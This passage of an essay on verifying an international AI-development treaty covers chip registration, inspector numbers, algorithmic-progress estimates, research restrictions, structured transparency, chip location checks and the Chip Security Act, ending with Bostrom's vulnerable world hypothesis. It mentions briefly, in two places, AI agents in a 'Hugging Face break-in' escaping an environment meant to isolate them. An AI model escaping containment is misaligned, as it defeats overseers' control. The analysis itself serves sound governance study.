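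| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The two columns nearly match. If the timetable held, inspectors would reach most clusters before the owners could finish a forbidden run started on the first day. The exceptions are the very largest sites, which governments can find in advance. The articles of the draft are stricter and give countries 120 days to register everything above 16 H100s. The longer timetable, which comes from an appendix, looks more realistic for small clusters, which the paper predicts will be difficult to find.

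The number of sites also determines how many inspectors the authority needs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough to power 100 H100s. The US nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial power plant. At that rate, the data centres above 10 MW would need between 670 and 2,650 inspectors, and those above 0.1 MW between 20,000 and 60,000. Many of these data centres contain no AI chips, but the estimate probably missed some sites, and companies have built more since. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals.

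### Training runs and finished models

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell whether a developer is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one (inference). An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), describes several ways to distinguish the two. A data centre could keep a register of its computing jobs and show that too few hours were left over for a forbidden run. Inspectors could repeat some of the jobs on computers that both sides trust to check that the register is accurate.

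Another method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so slow connections would prevent large training runs but still let people use a chatbot. Inspectors can check the cables without reading what customers type. The method may stop working if researchers invent ways of training that need less communication.

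Installing cameras and slower cables costs little compared with the chips. Tools that let inspectors see less would take longer, and Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring features for new chips to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states could do if they did not trust the monitoring. They could demand to see every job on every AI chip, or they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. The second option would protect secrets but deprive everyone of the chips' services.

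Under the draft treaty, a developer who wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show officials the training data, which might include health records, bank details or trade secrets. Officials could not copy the data, and the site would log their access. These precautions would limit the harm from an honest inspector more than from a spy, and some inspectors would work for a rival government.

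A trained model is stored as a file of weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on much less hardware than it took to train. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the only chance to monitor the use of a dangerous model may be to keep its weights inside a few closely guarded data centres. Protecting the weights against the most capable intelligence agencies could take many years of work. Once the developer has published the weights, it is too late to confine them. The MIRI treaty would let people use models whose weights are already public and forbid only large amounts of further training.

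For this reason Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Controlling inference, they write, would need more invasive measures, and some small models already run on a laptop. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Their treaty depends on that still being true when it takes effect. A search for forbidden training runs would not have detected the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

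### Why the watched area grows

Scher and Thiergart also ask how much computing hardware an authority would have to monitor. If everything goes well, the 50 largest data centres in the world might be enough, but they think the authority will more likely have to monitor much more, especially as time passes, possibly including consumer hardware such as the graphics chips in gaming computers. They do not estimate how much this would cost. They note that monitoring home computers could violate privacy rights, that monitoring military data centres could expose secrets, and that rerunning people's computing jobs is more invasive than installing cameras. They expect the danger from AI to outweigh these drawbacks in most cases.

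Monitoring would have to cover more over time, mainly because researchers keep finding better algorithms, which let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If algorithms improve threefold every year, a developer could match it with about 1,000 in 2024.

Suppose a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will be 10^26 / r^5 after five years. The table shows the result for three values of r, assuming that a developer is willing to wait 100 days, that each H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, as in MIRI's calculations, and that a chip costs about $31,000.

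| Improvement per year | FLOP needed after five years | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 11,600 | $360 million |
| 3 times | 4 × 10^23 | 48 | $1.5 million |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2 | $60,000 |
| 16 times | 10^20 | 1, for about a day | $31,000 |

Today only companies and states with a large data centre could carry out this project. If the computation it requires falls by a factor of 3 each year, tens of thousands of organisations could carry it out by 2031, including many universities and medium-sized firms. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, anyone who could afford an expensive car could buy the equipment by then. At a factor of 16, the authority would have to consider every owner of a single chip. MIRI's registration rule would fail at the two faster rates, because the project would need far fewer than 16 chips. At the fastest rate, the project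 would also fall below 10^22 operations, the level at which supervision begins, after a little more than three years.

Chips are improving too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30% a year, which would reduce the cost in the second row from $1.5 million to about $400,000 over five years. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several data centres, so an authority can no longer assume that only the largest data centres matter.

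Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress precisely. The usual figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an improvement of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

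Developers also improve models after the main phase of training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that this adds another factor of 3 a year, which would bring the total to about 9. Other measures of progress give scattered results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models trained with similar amounts of compute and finds that capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 points a year on its scale, with a median of about 0.4. A rate of 16 times a year is faster than any central estimate. It might become realistic if AI systems did much of the research themselves, which Scher and Thiergart think could happen relatively early.

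There is also some evidence that better algorithms help small training runs less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the headline estimate of a 22,000-fold improvement over ten years with the gains at different scales. At 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the improvement may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year. Most of the measured gains came from the switch to the transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. If algorithms continue to help large training runs most, the table exaggerates how quickly dangerous projects will shrink to a few chips. It is hard to say by how much, because even the last row involves about ten thousand times more compute than those small experiments.

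Home computers are far from enough to train a leading AI model today. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate that training one such model would require between 5 and 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run spread over many places had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of the leading models, and it used specialised AI chips. This is a good reason not to monitor households now. But if the compute requirement fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would be 243 times smaller after five years, and the same estimate would drop to between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent of the world's devices.

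Meanwhile the richest developers keep moving ahead, with the largest training runs growing by a factor of about 5 each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the danger came only from the most capable models at any given time, an authority could keep watching the few companies that train them. Some dangers might work this way, because defenders with better models could protect everyone else. But a model that can help start a pandemic remains dangerous after a better one appears. For a fixed level of danger, the authority has to track the falling amount of computing power needed to reach it.

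### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues want to slow this process by restricting research. Without such restrictions, they argue, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers effectively and think it would be morally undesirable to try. They also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, which reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery, or an entirely different approach to AI that needed little compute, could make the treaty's limits too high.

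The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on how to train AI outside monitored facilities and how to design better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. This boundary would be hard to draw, for the reason Goertzel and Pitt gave about narrow AI and AGI. A cheaper way to train a model on X-ray images, for example, may well work for other models too.

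Even limits that only slowed research would greatly reduce the number of people who had to be watched. In the example above, suppose such limits cut the rate of improvement from a factor of 3 a year to a factor of 1.5. After five years, the dangerous project would need about 1,500 H100s instead of 48. Inspectors would have some chance of finding a cluster of that size, and very few people could afford one.

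Governments that joined the treaty would have to ban the research it prohibits within their borders, and could not fund, teach or publish it. These rules affect speech as well as property. If the US government takes a company's chips for a public purpose, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay compensation. Money does not replace a scientist's freedom to publish an idea, which the First Amendment protects. Other people also lose the chance to read the work and find mistakes in it, including ones that matter for safety.

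Scher and colleagues find their closest precedent in nuclear secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to make nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so the constitutional question remains open. The United States also used its arms export rules to restrict encryption until 1996. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their task is harder, because nuclear weapons research began mostly in secret government programmes, while thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to train advanced AI models.

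An authority would have to watch people to enforce the limits on research. By one estimate, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, perhaps a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. The treaty would allow officials to interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. It would also protect people who report violations and offer them asylum. Monitoring a few hundred specialists might be bearable, especially if governments also paid them to do other work, as the United States and its partners did for former Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. But researchers would be watched because of what they know, even if no one suspected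 them of breaking a rule.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using software to search the code on registered clusters for unfamiliar training methods that are relevant to advanced AI. Finding one would suggest that someone had done forbidden research. This would expose less about individuals than interviews do, but it could detect research only if someone eventually used it on a registered cluster. Scher and colleagues admit that a project with a few researchers and ordinary computers might escape notice.

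### Are AI chips like uranium?

International inspectors have monitored uranium for decades without turning member states into dictatorships, and advocates of a treaty hope they could do the same with AI chips. David Schneider-Joseph, writing as thedavidsj, rejects the analogy in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*. He has expertise in AI computing and advised the US government on chip export controls.

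Schneider-Joseph points out that uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity has countless uses, but inspectors can stop at the power station without checking how people use the power. AI chips are a general-purpose technology, so inspectors can detect misuse only by looking at what people do with them. He spent months searching for a technical method that would identify only the excessively risky uses and preserve the privacy of nearly all the others, and concluded that there probably isn't one. He supports some export controls and would require companies that rent out chips to know their customers. But he thinks that control of the world's computing power could help someone establish a permanent authoritarian society, and that this danger is probably greater than the one such control would prevent.

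The best reply in the MIRI draft is that inspectors need not look beyond data centres, much as they need not look beyond power stations. Scher and colleagues want to prevent large-scale training and leave people free to run existing models, rather than sort every use of a chip into safe and dangerous. Large-scale training needs many chips with fast connections, so inspectors could count the chips and limit the connections without reading anyone's messages. A person with a gaming computer would be far below the threshold, and the limits on research are partly meant to keep dangerous training beyond the reach of such computers.

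This reply answers much of the objection as long as training is the dangerous step and still requires a large cluster. Schneider-Joseph could respond that inspectors would see the data behind many harmless models, and that customers would depend on whoever could switch off the chips. But that is much less than surveillance of everyone who uses a computer. His argument is stronger if a few chips are enough for training, or if an existing model is dangerous to run, because an inspector would then have to distinguish one use of it from another. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that monitoring will become harder and more expensive the longer AI advances before a treaty takes effect, and might become impossible.

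## Checking compliance without exposing everything

An inspector who enters a data centre to count chips may also learn what its owner is working on, how reliable the equipment is and who the customers are. If she works for a rival government, it may value that information more than the count. Arms control negotiators have struggled with this problem for decades.

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites, but each visit would also have given them a chance to spy. The two sides disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed later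 that year did not cover underground tests.

### Why proof of compliance gives away secrets

An arms control agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that one side gains a military advantage. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls this the transparency-security trade-off. For example, a state that wants to prove it has no forbidden missiles at its bases must reveal where the bases are, which gives its enemy a list of targets. Inspectors can also notice other secrets while checking compliance. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely gathered intelligence, and both governments quietly accepted it.

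States avoid the problem when they can check compliance from outside. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that the United States never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, but that it and the Soviet Union both observed the treaty until 1986. Each watched the other with satellites and other intelligence, and neither used concealment to impede the monitoring. Morić and Korda think a new agreement could work similarly, with each side opening its missile silo doors when the other's satellites pass over. Satellites are less useful for AI because they can find a large data centre but cannot show which program is running inside.

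*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two features of a technology affect how hard this trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more secrets in doing so when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies and compared the agreements that states had reached on them.

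| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: states have many ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: limited inspections are enough |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states accept intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right of the table a "dead zone". They classified the 24 cases behind this pattern themselves and deliberately set politics aside, so the pattern shows where negotiators can expect trouble but doesn't prove that negotiations will fail.

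AI chips are close to the dead zone. A large training cluster is easier to monitor than a germ laboratory, but Daley points out that the same cluster may run commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

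Daley also thinks the problem can reinforce itself. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the agreement a reason to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Better software can make this worse because it helps inspectors draw conclusions from harmless-looking data, including data stored years earlier. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept.

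### Visits and location checks

Governments could begin site inspections immediately. The owner gives inspectors a list of chips and lets them into the building, where they count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The inspectors don't need to read anything the chips are processing, but they do see the layout and the equipment. The main cost is paying the inspectors. If each inspector cost $200,000 a year, the 670 to 2,650 that the largest data centres might need would cost $134 million to $530 million a year.

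A location check shows only how far away a chip could be, but it requires no visit. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, which replies with an authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is no more than 800 kilometres away and cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply after 30 milliseconds would prove much less, because the delay could come from a slow network.

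The authority learns which chip replied and roughly where it is, but nothing about what it is computing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a version that reveals even less, in which neighbouring systems confirm they are still together without giving their exact location.

Location checks are cheap and nearly ready. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, excluding the cost of investigating chips that return a suspicious result or no result. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip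 Exports* recommends starting with delay checks and following up with a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong, so that inspectors would disturb only the owners whose chips were flagged.

### Signed records and repeated work

Inspectors need trustworthy records of what chips have been doing. A secure processor attached to a chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compute a fingerprint of each one. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if the snapshot changes at all, and nobody can practically reconstruct the snapshot from it. The processor signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and the inspector receives a list of signed fingerprints and times. She learns which chip produced each record and that nobody has altered it since, while the company keeps the model's weights, training data and code private. She learns little else from the list alone, but it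 commits the company to one account of the work, which she can test later.

Scher and Thiergart describe a family of such devices called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. In November 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nvidia already sells chips with a related feature called a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only approved code. Inspectors could use it to test a finished model without seeing the weights, and to confirm from the model's fingerprint that the company was running the same model for customers. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state. In August 2026 Daley still called it a conjecture that AI monitoring could be made filterable in a contest between states.

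The next step is to repeat part of the work. The company gives two successive snapshots, and the data and code it used between them, to a data centre that both sides trust. The data centre starts from the first snapshot, repeats the computation and checks that the result matches the second. The inspector learns only whether they match. Repeating a small sample takes little computation compared with the original run, but someone first has to build a data centre that two rival governments both trust not to leak secrets or falsify results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

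### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physicists have designed a version for checking nuclear warheads. The inspector has one warhead that she knows is genuine and wants to know whether a second is identical, but the host will not reveal the design. They shine neutrons through both and count how many reach each of many detectors. If 600 neutrons would reach a detector through a genuine warhead, the host secretly preloads that detector with 400 counts, and preloads the others so that each should also finish at 1,000. If both warheads are genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 everywhere and learns nothing about their shape. She chooses at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead, so the host cannot prepare a special set for a fake.

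Cryptographers can do something similar for computing. A company would publish a fingerprint of its program and data, along with a mathematical proof that running the program on the data produced a particular model in fewer than a stated number of steps. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the program, the data or the model, and without relying on a trusted data centre. But constructing such a proof commonly takes thousands of times more computation than running the program, so this is impractical for a large training run. Companies can use proofs for smaller statements, such as that the numbers in a register add up to the reported total.

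Even with a perfect proof, some questions would remain political. Daley notes that such a proof cannot settle how much remaining risk a government should accept, or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

### AI inspectors

Shulman suggests that machines could serve as treaty inspectors, which would allow inspections to answer much broader questions. An AI inspector could read the code, the unfinished model and the engineers' messages to each other, then report only whether there had been a violation. The host would run the inspector on a sealed computer and erase it afterwards, so unlike a human inspector, it would keep no memory of what it had seen.

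The computing would be cheap compared with a staff of human experts, but building an inspector that both governments trust would be much harder. Scher and Thiergart think that a mutually trusted AI system could check complicated properties without revealing secrets, but only if the technology develops favourably. Vaynman explains that trust is difficult even with simpler instruments, because a tool's owner may have to reveal how it works to show that it collects only the agreed information. Even the developer of a language model cannot fully explain why the model gives a particular answer. The Hugging Face break-in is another reason for caution, because those agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

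A one-word report of "violation" also creates a problem, because the accused government would ask for evidence that the inspector could not provide without disclosing the secrets it was supposed to protect. An AI inspector seems more useful for deciding where people should look than for delivering the final verdict.

An agreement is possible even though these tools are immature. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, even at short notice, although they say that most of the methods they examined need years of research. States that could not wait for that research would rely on inspectors and accept more exposure.

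### One training run, from declaration to verdict

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement like the one Daley uses as his test case. Developers must declare any training run above 10^25 FLOP in advance and let a joint secretariat monitor it. An American company declares that next month it will use 10,000 H100s for a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, the run will take 5 million chip-hours, or about 21 days. The company hands over fingerprints of the training program and the starting model but keeps the originals.

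Inspectors have already counted the chips, and location checks confirm that they are still there. During the run, the chips sign a record of their work every hour. The company sends these records to the secretariat every day, because a cluster of this size could complete an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. A monthly audit might find the violation only after the company had finished the model and copied it, and Daley says that a system this slow does not provide a warning.

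The secretariat then divides the declared run into 5,000 segments of 1,000 chip-hours each and chooses some at random for the trusted data centre to repeat. If a share q of the segments is false and the data centre always recognises a false one, the chance of finding at least one in n segments is about 1 − (1 − q)^n. An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8 million chip-hours. If the company had hidden it inside the declared run, about 56 per cent of the segments would be false. Checking six would then give a 99 per cent chance of revealing the deception, and checking 20 would miss it less than once in a million times. Repeating 20 segments would take 20,000 chip-hours, or $40,000 at $2 per chip-hour, so sampling costs little when the rule concerns only very large runs. If only 1 per cent of the segments were false, the secretariat would have to check more than 400 to have the same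 99 per cent chance.

Finally, the secretariat adds up the hours. The cluster had 7.2 million chip-hours available that month, and the declared run accounts for 5 million. The remaining 2.2 million are enough for 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the limit, so the secretariat reports that the site has complied. But two such months would leave enough unexplained time for an undeclared run, so the secretariat also has to check some of the smaller jobs.

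The Chinese government learns that the company complied and, from the declaration, how large the run was and when it took place. It does not learn the model's design or training data. But over several years the declarations might reveal how often the company runs major experiments, and gaps in the records might show how often its chips fail. If a segment does not match, the secretariat asks for an explanation and then for access to the site. The company then loses some privacy, even if a broken chip caused the mismatch.

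### Structured transparency and its limits

Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke, Ben Garfinkel and co-authors (2020) use "structured transparency" as a general name for such arrangements. An inspector learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. Better detection therefore doesn't always require an equal loss of privacy. A sniffer dog at an airport can detect explosives in a suitcase without anyone reading the owner's letters, whereas a customs officer who opened the suitcase would see everything and might still miss the explosives. People often assume that the loss must equal the gain because the usual way to share information is to hand over a copy, which usually contains more than the recipient needs and which she can then use for anything.

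Trask and his co-authors divide the task into five parts, most of which appear in the training run example. Input privacy means the inspector can use data without seeing it, as in the sealed data centre. Input verification means the inspector can check that the data are genuine, which is what the signed records are for. Output verification means the inspector can check that the answer follows from the data, using a second computation or a cryptographic proof. Output privacy means nobody can work back from the answer to the data. Flow governance concerns who may change the rules about where information goes, so it depends on institutions as well as machines.

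Output privacy is hard to protect, even with yes-or-no answers. If an inspector could repeatedly ask whether a run was larger than a number she chose, ten answers would narrow its size to about a thousandth of the original range. The parties therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often inspectors ask them. Daley wants the technical body to measure how much information leaks when inspectors repeat questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work that reduced such leakage in six small verification tasks, but says this does not show that a whole treaty system could do the same against a state.

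Schneider-Joseph raises the strongest doubt about structured transparency. He looked for a way to identify dangerous uses of chips without exposing other users, but failed to find one. He says Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who in 2023 proposed checking training runs by repeating parts of them, had also hoped for such a mechanism.

His conclusion hardly affects location checks or chip counts, which don't distinguish between uses. It has more effect on signed records, repeated segments and cryptographic proofs. These methods can show that a company ran a particular program, or that a run stayed below a certain size, because both claims can be defined exactly. Cryptography cannot prove that "nobody used this model to plan an attack", because that claim has no exact definition. Someone would have to decide what counts as planning an attack and then apply that judgement to private conversations.

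Only an AI inspector could attempt this, so Schneider-Joseph's objection applies to it most directly. Such an inspector might one day recognise dangerous uses reliably and report only those. It would still have to read everyone's work, and users would have to trust whoever decided what counts as dangerous.

### The Chip Security Act

Location checks on advanced AI chips are one of the simpler tools, and the United States may soon require them by law. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from bringing these chips to China. Its sponsors are mainly concerned with military and economic competition, but a treaty against runaway AI could use the same checks.

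Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. The package still had to pass, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

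The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The tracking requirement may be lighter than it sounds. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips. The version that a House committee approved 42–0 in March 2026 did not force companies to use location technology and accepted some existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

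The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia gave better evidence on 30 November, when it announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify where chips are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the software covers more than 100,000 of Nvidia's data-centre chips. That is about one in 200 of the world's leading AI chips, so it shows that tracking is possible but not that it works everywhere.

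Trade associations want proof that the technology works at a global scale before the law takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that nobody can provide this proof while the industry opposes deployment. It also argues that reliable checks would let the government approve more exports, since officials could see where the chips went.

Nvidia has also played down the smuggling, telling MIT Technology Review in October that the known diversion was tiny compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Both could be true, but that many chips would be a serious gap in a treaty that tried to account for every large cluster.

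The dispute over remote disabling is more about power than feasibility. Nvidia has publicly opposed back doors, kill switches and spyware in its chips. A hacker who took over a kill switch might be able to shut down hospitals or banks that relied on the chips, and foreign customers might not buy hardware that Washington could turn off. The bill's sponsors respond that it doesn't require a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the original draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Infobae reports that the bill would let officials find diverted chips but not switch them off.

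Foster wants to go further than location checks. In 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop improperly licensed chips from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced processor to have a licence and verify it before going online. While a location check shows roughly where a chip is, a licence check would let the government stop the owner's work without looking at it. Keeping the work private would therefore not protect the owner from the kind of control that Schneider-Joseph fears.

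## Watching everyone: the vulnerable world argument and its price

Inspectors can leave private life alone as long as a dangerous project needs something rare, such as a large cluster of AI chips. If one person could cause a catastrophe with things that every household owns, inspectors would have nothing rare to track, and an authority that wanted to prevent the catastrophe would have to watch people. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would follow if such a technology existed. He gave the most detailed description in this debate of what watching everyone might involve, and a rough estimate of what it would cost.

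### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. No black ball has come out so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

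Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom imagines a world in which it needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed why. The police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but never all of them. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live without electricity, among informers and police raids.

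Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

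The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many people are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

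Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

A technology could devastate civilisation in several ways, and surveillance does not help equally with all of them.

| Bostrom's label | How the disaster happens | His example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
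| Type-2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | A way to bind powerful states |
| Type-2b | Very many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Rules that every state enforces |
| Type-0 | A technology carries a danger that nobody has noticed | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Caution before the first use |

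A Type-1 technology can be extremely easy to use and moderately harmful, or moderately easy to use and extremely harmful. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, so Bostrom doubts that such a world would count as vulnerable. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

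He considers four general remedies and finds two of them weak. Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic, and he counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Governments and scientists can still slow down particular lines of work and speed up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This may delay the danger, but it offers no lasting protection if defence remains harder than attack.

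The other weak remedy is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone alive, and he treats these possibilities as roughly equally likely. The number of willing users needed to devastate civilisation is therefore uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving the residual reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is 10 per cent of a range covering three powers of ten and 5 per cent of a range covering six.

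This leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong governance between them. Preventive policing would deal with the lone bomb-maker, and global governance would deal with states that threaten each other. Some dangers would require both, because a germ that any individual could release would threaten everyone if even one state failed to watch its citizens. Bostrom accepts the harsh implication that a state that refused to watch its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community, much like a failed state that shelters pirates.

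Waiting until a black ball appears before building the surveillance system may leave too little time, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might be very short. For example, if a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anyone could use it to kill millions, the authorities might have only days or hours to respond. Bostrom therefore suggests that a state might build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He admits that keeping such a system ready could make oppression more likely, even if its builders never meant to use it fully.

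### Does the paper recommend mass surveillance?

Bostrom (2019) presented the argument at the TED conference that April, in *How civilization could destroy itself*. Reporters treated it as a proposal. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it identifies two weaknesses in the present world order and describes what a general ability to correct them would require.

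The text partly supports him. He calls his conclusion a pro tanto reason for surveillance, meaning one that stronger reasons may outweigh. He also writes that he will say almost nothing about the downsides because they are already well known. But he writes in the paper's opening summary for policymakers that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

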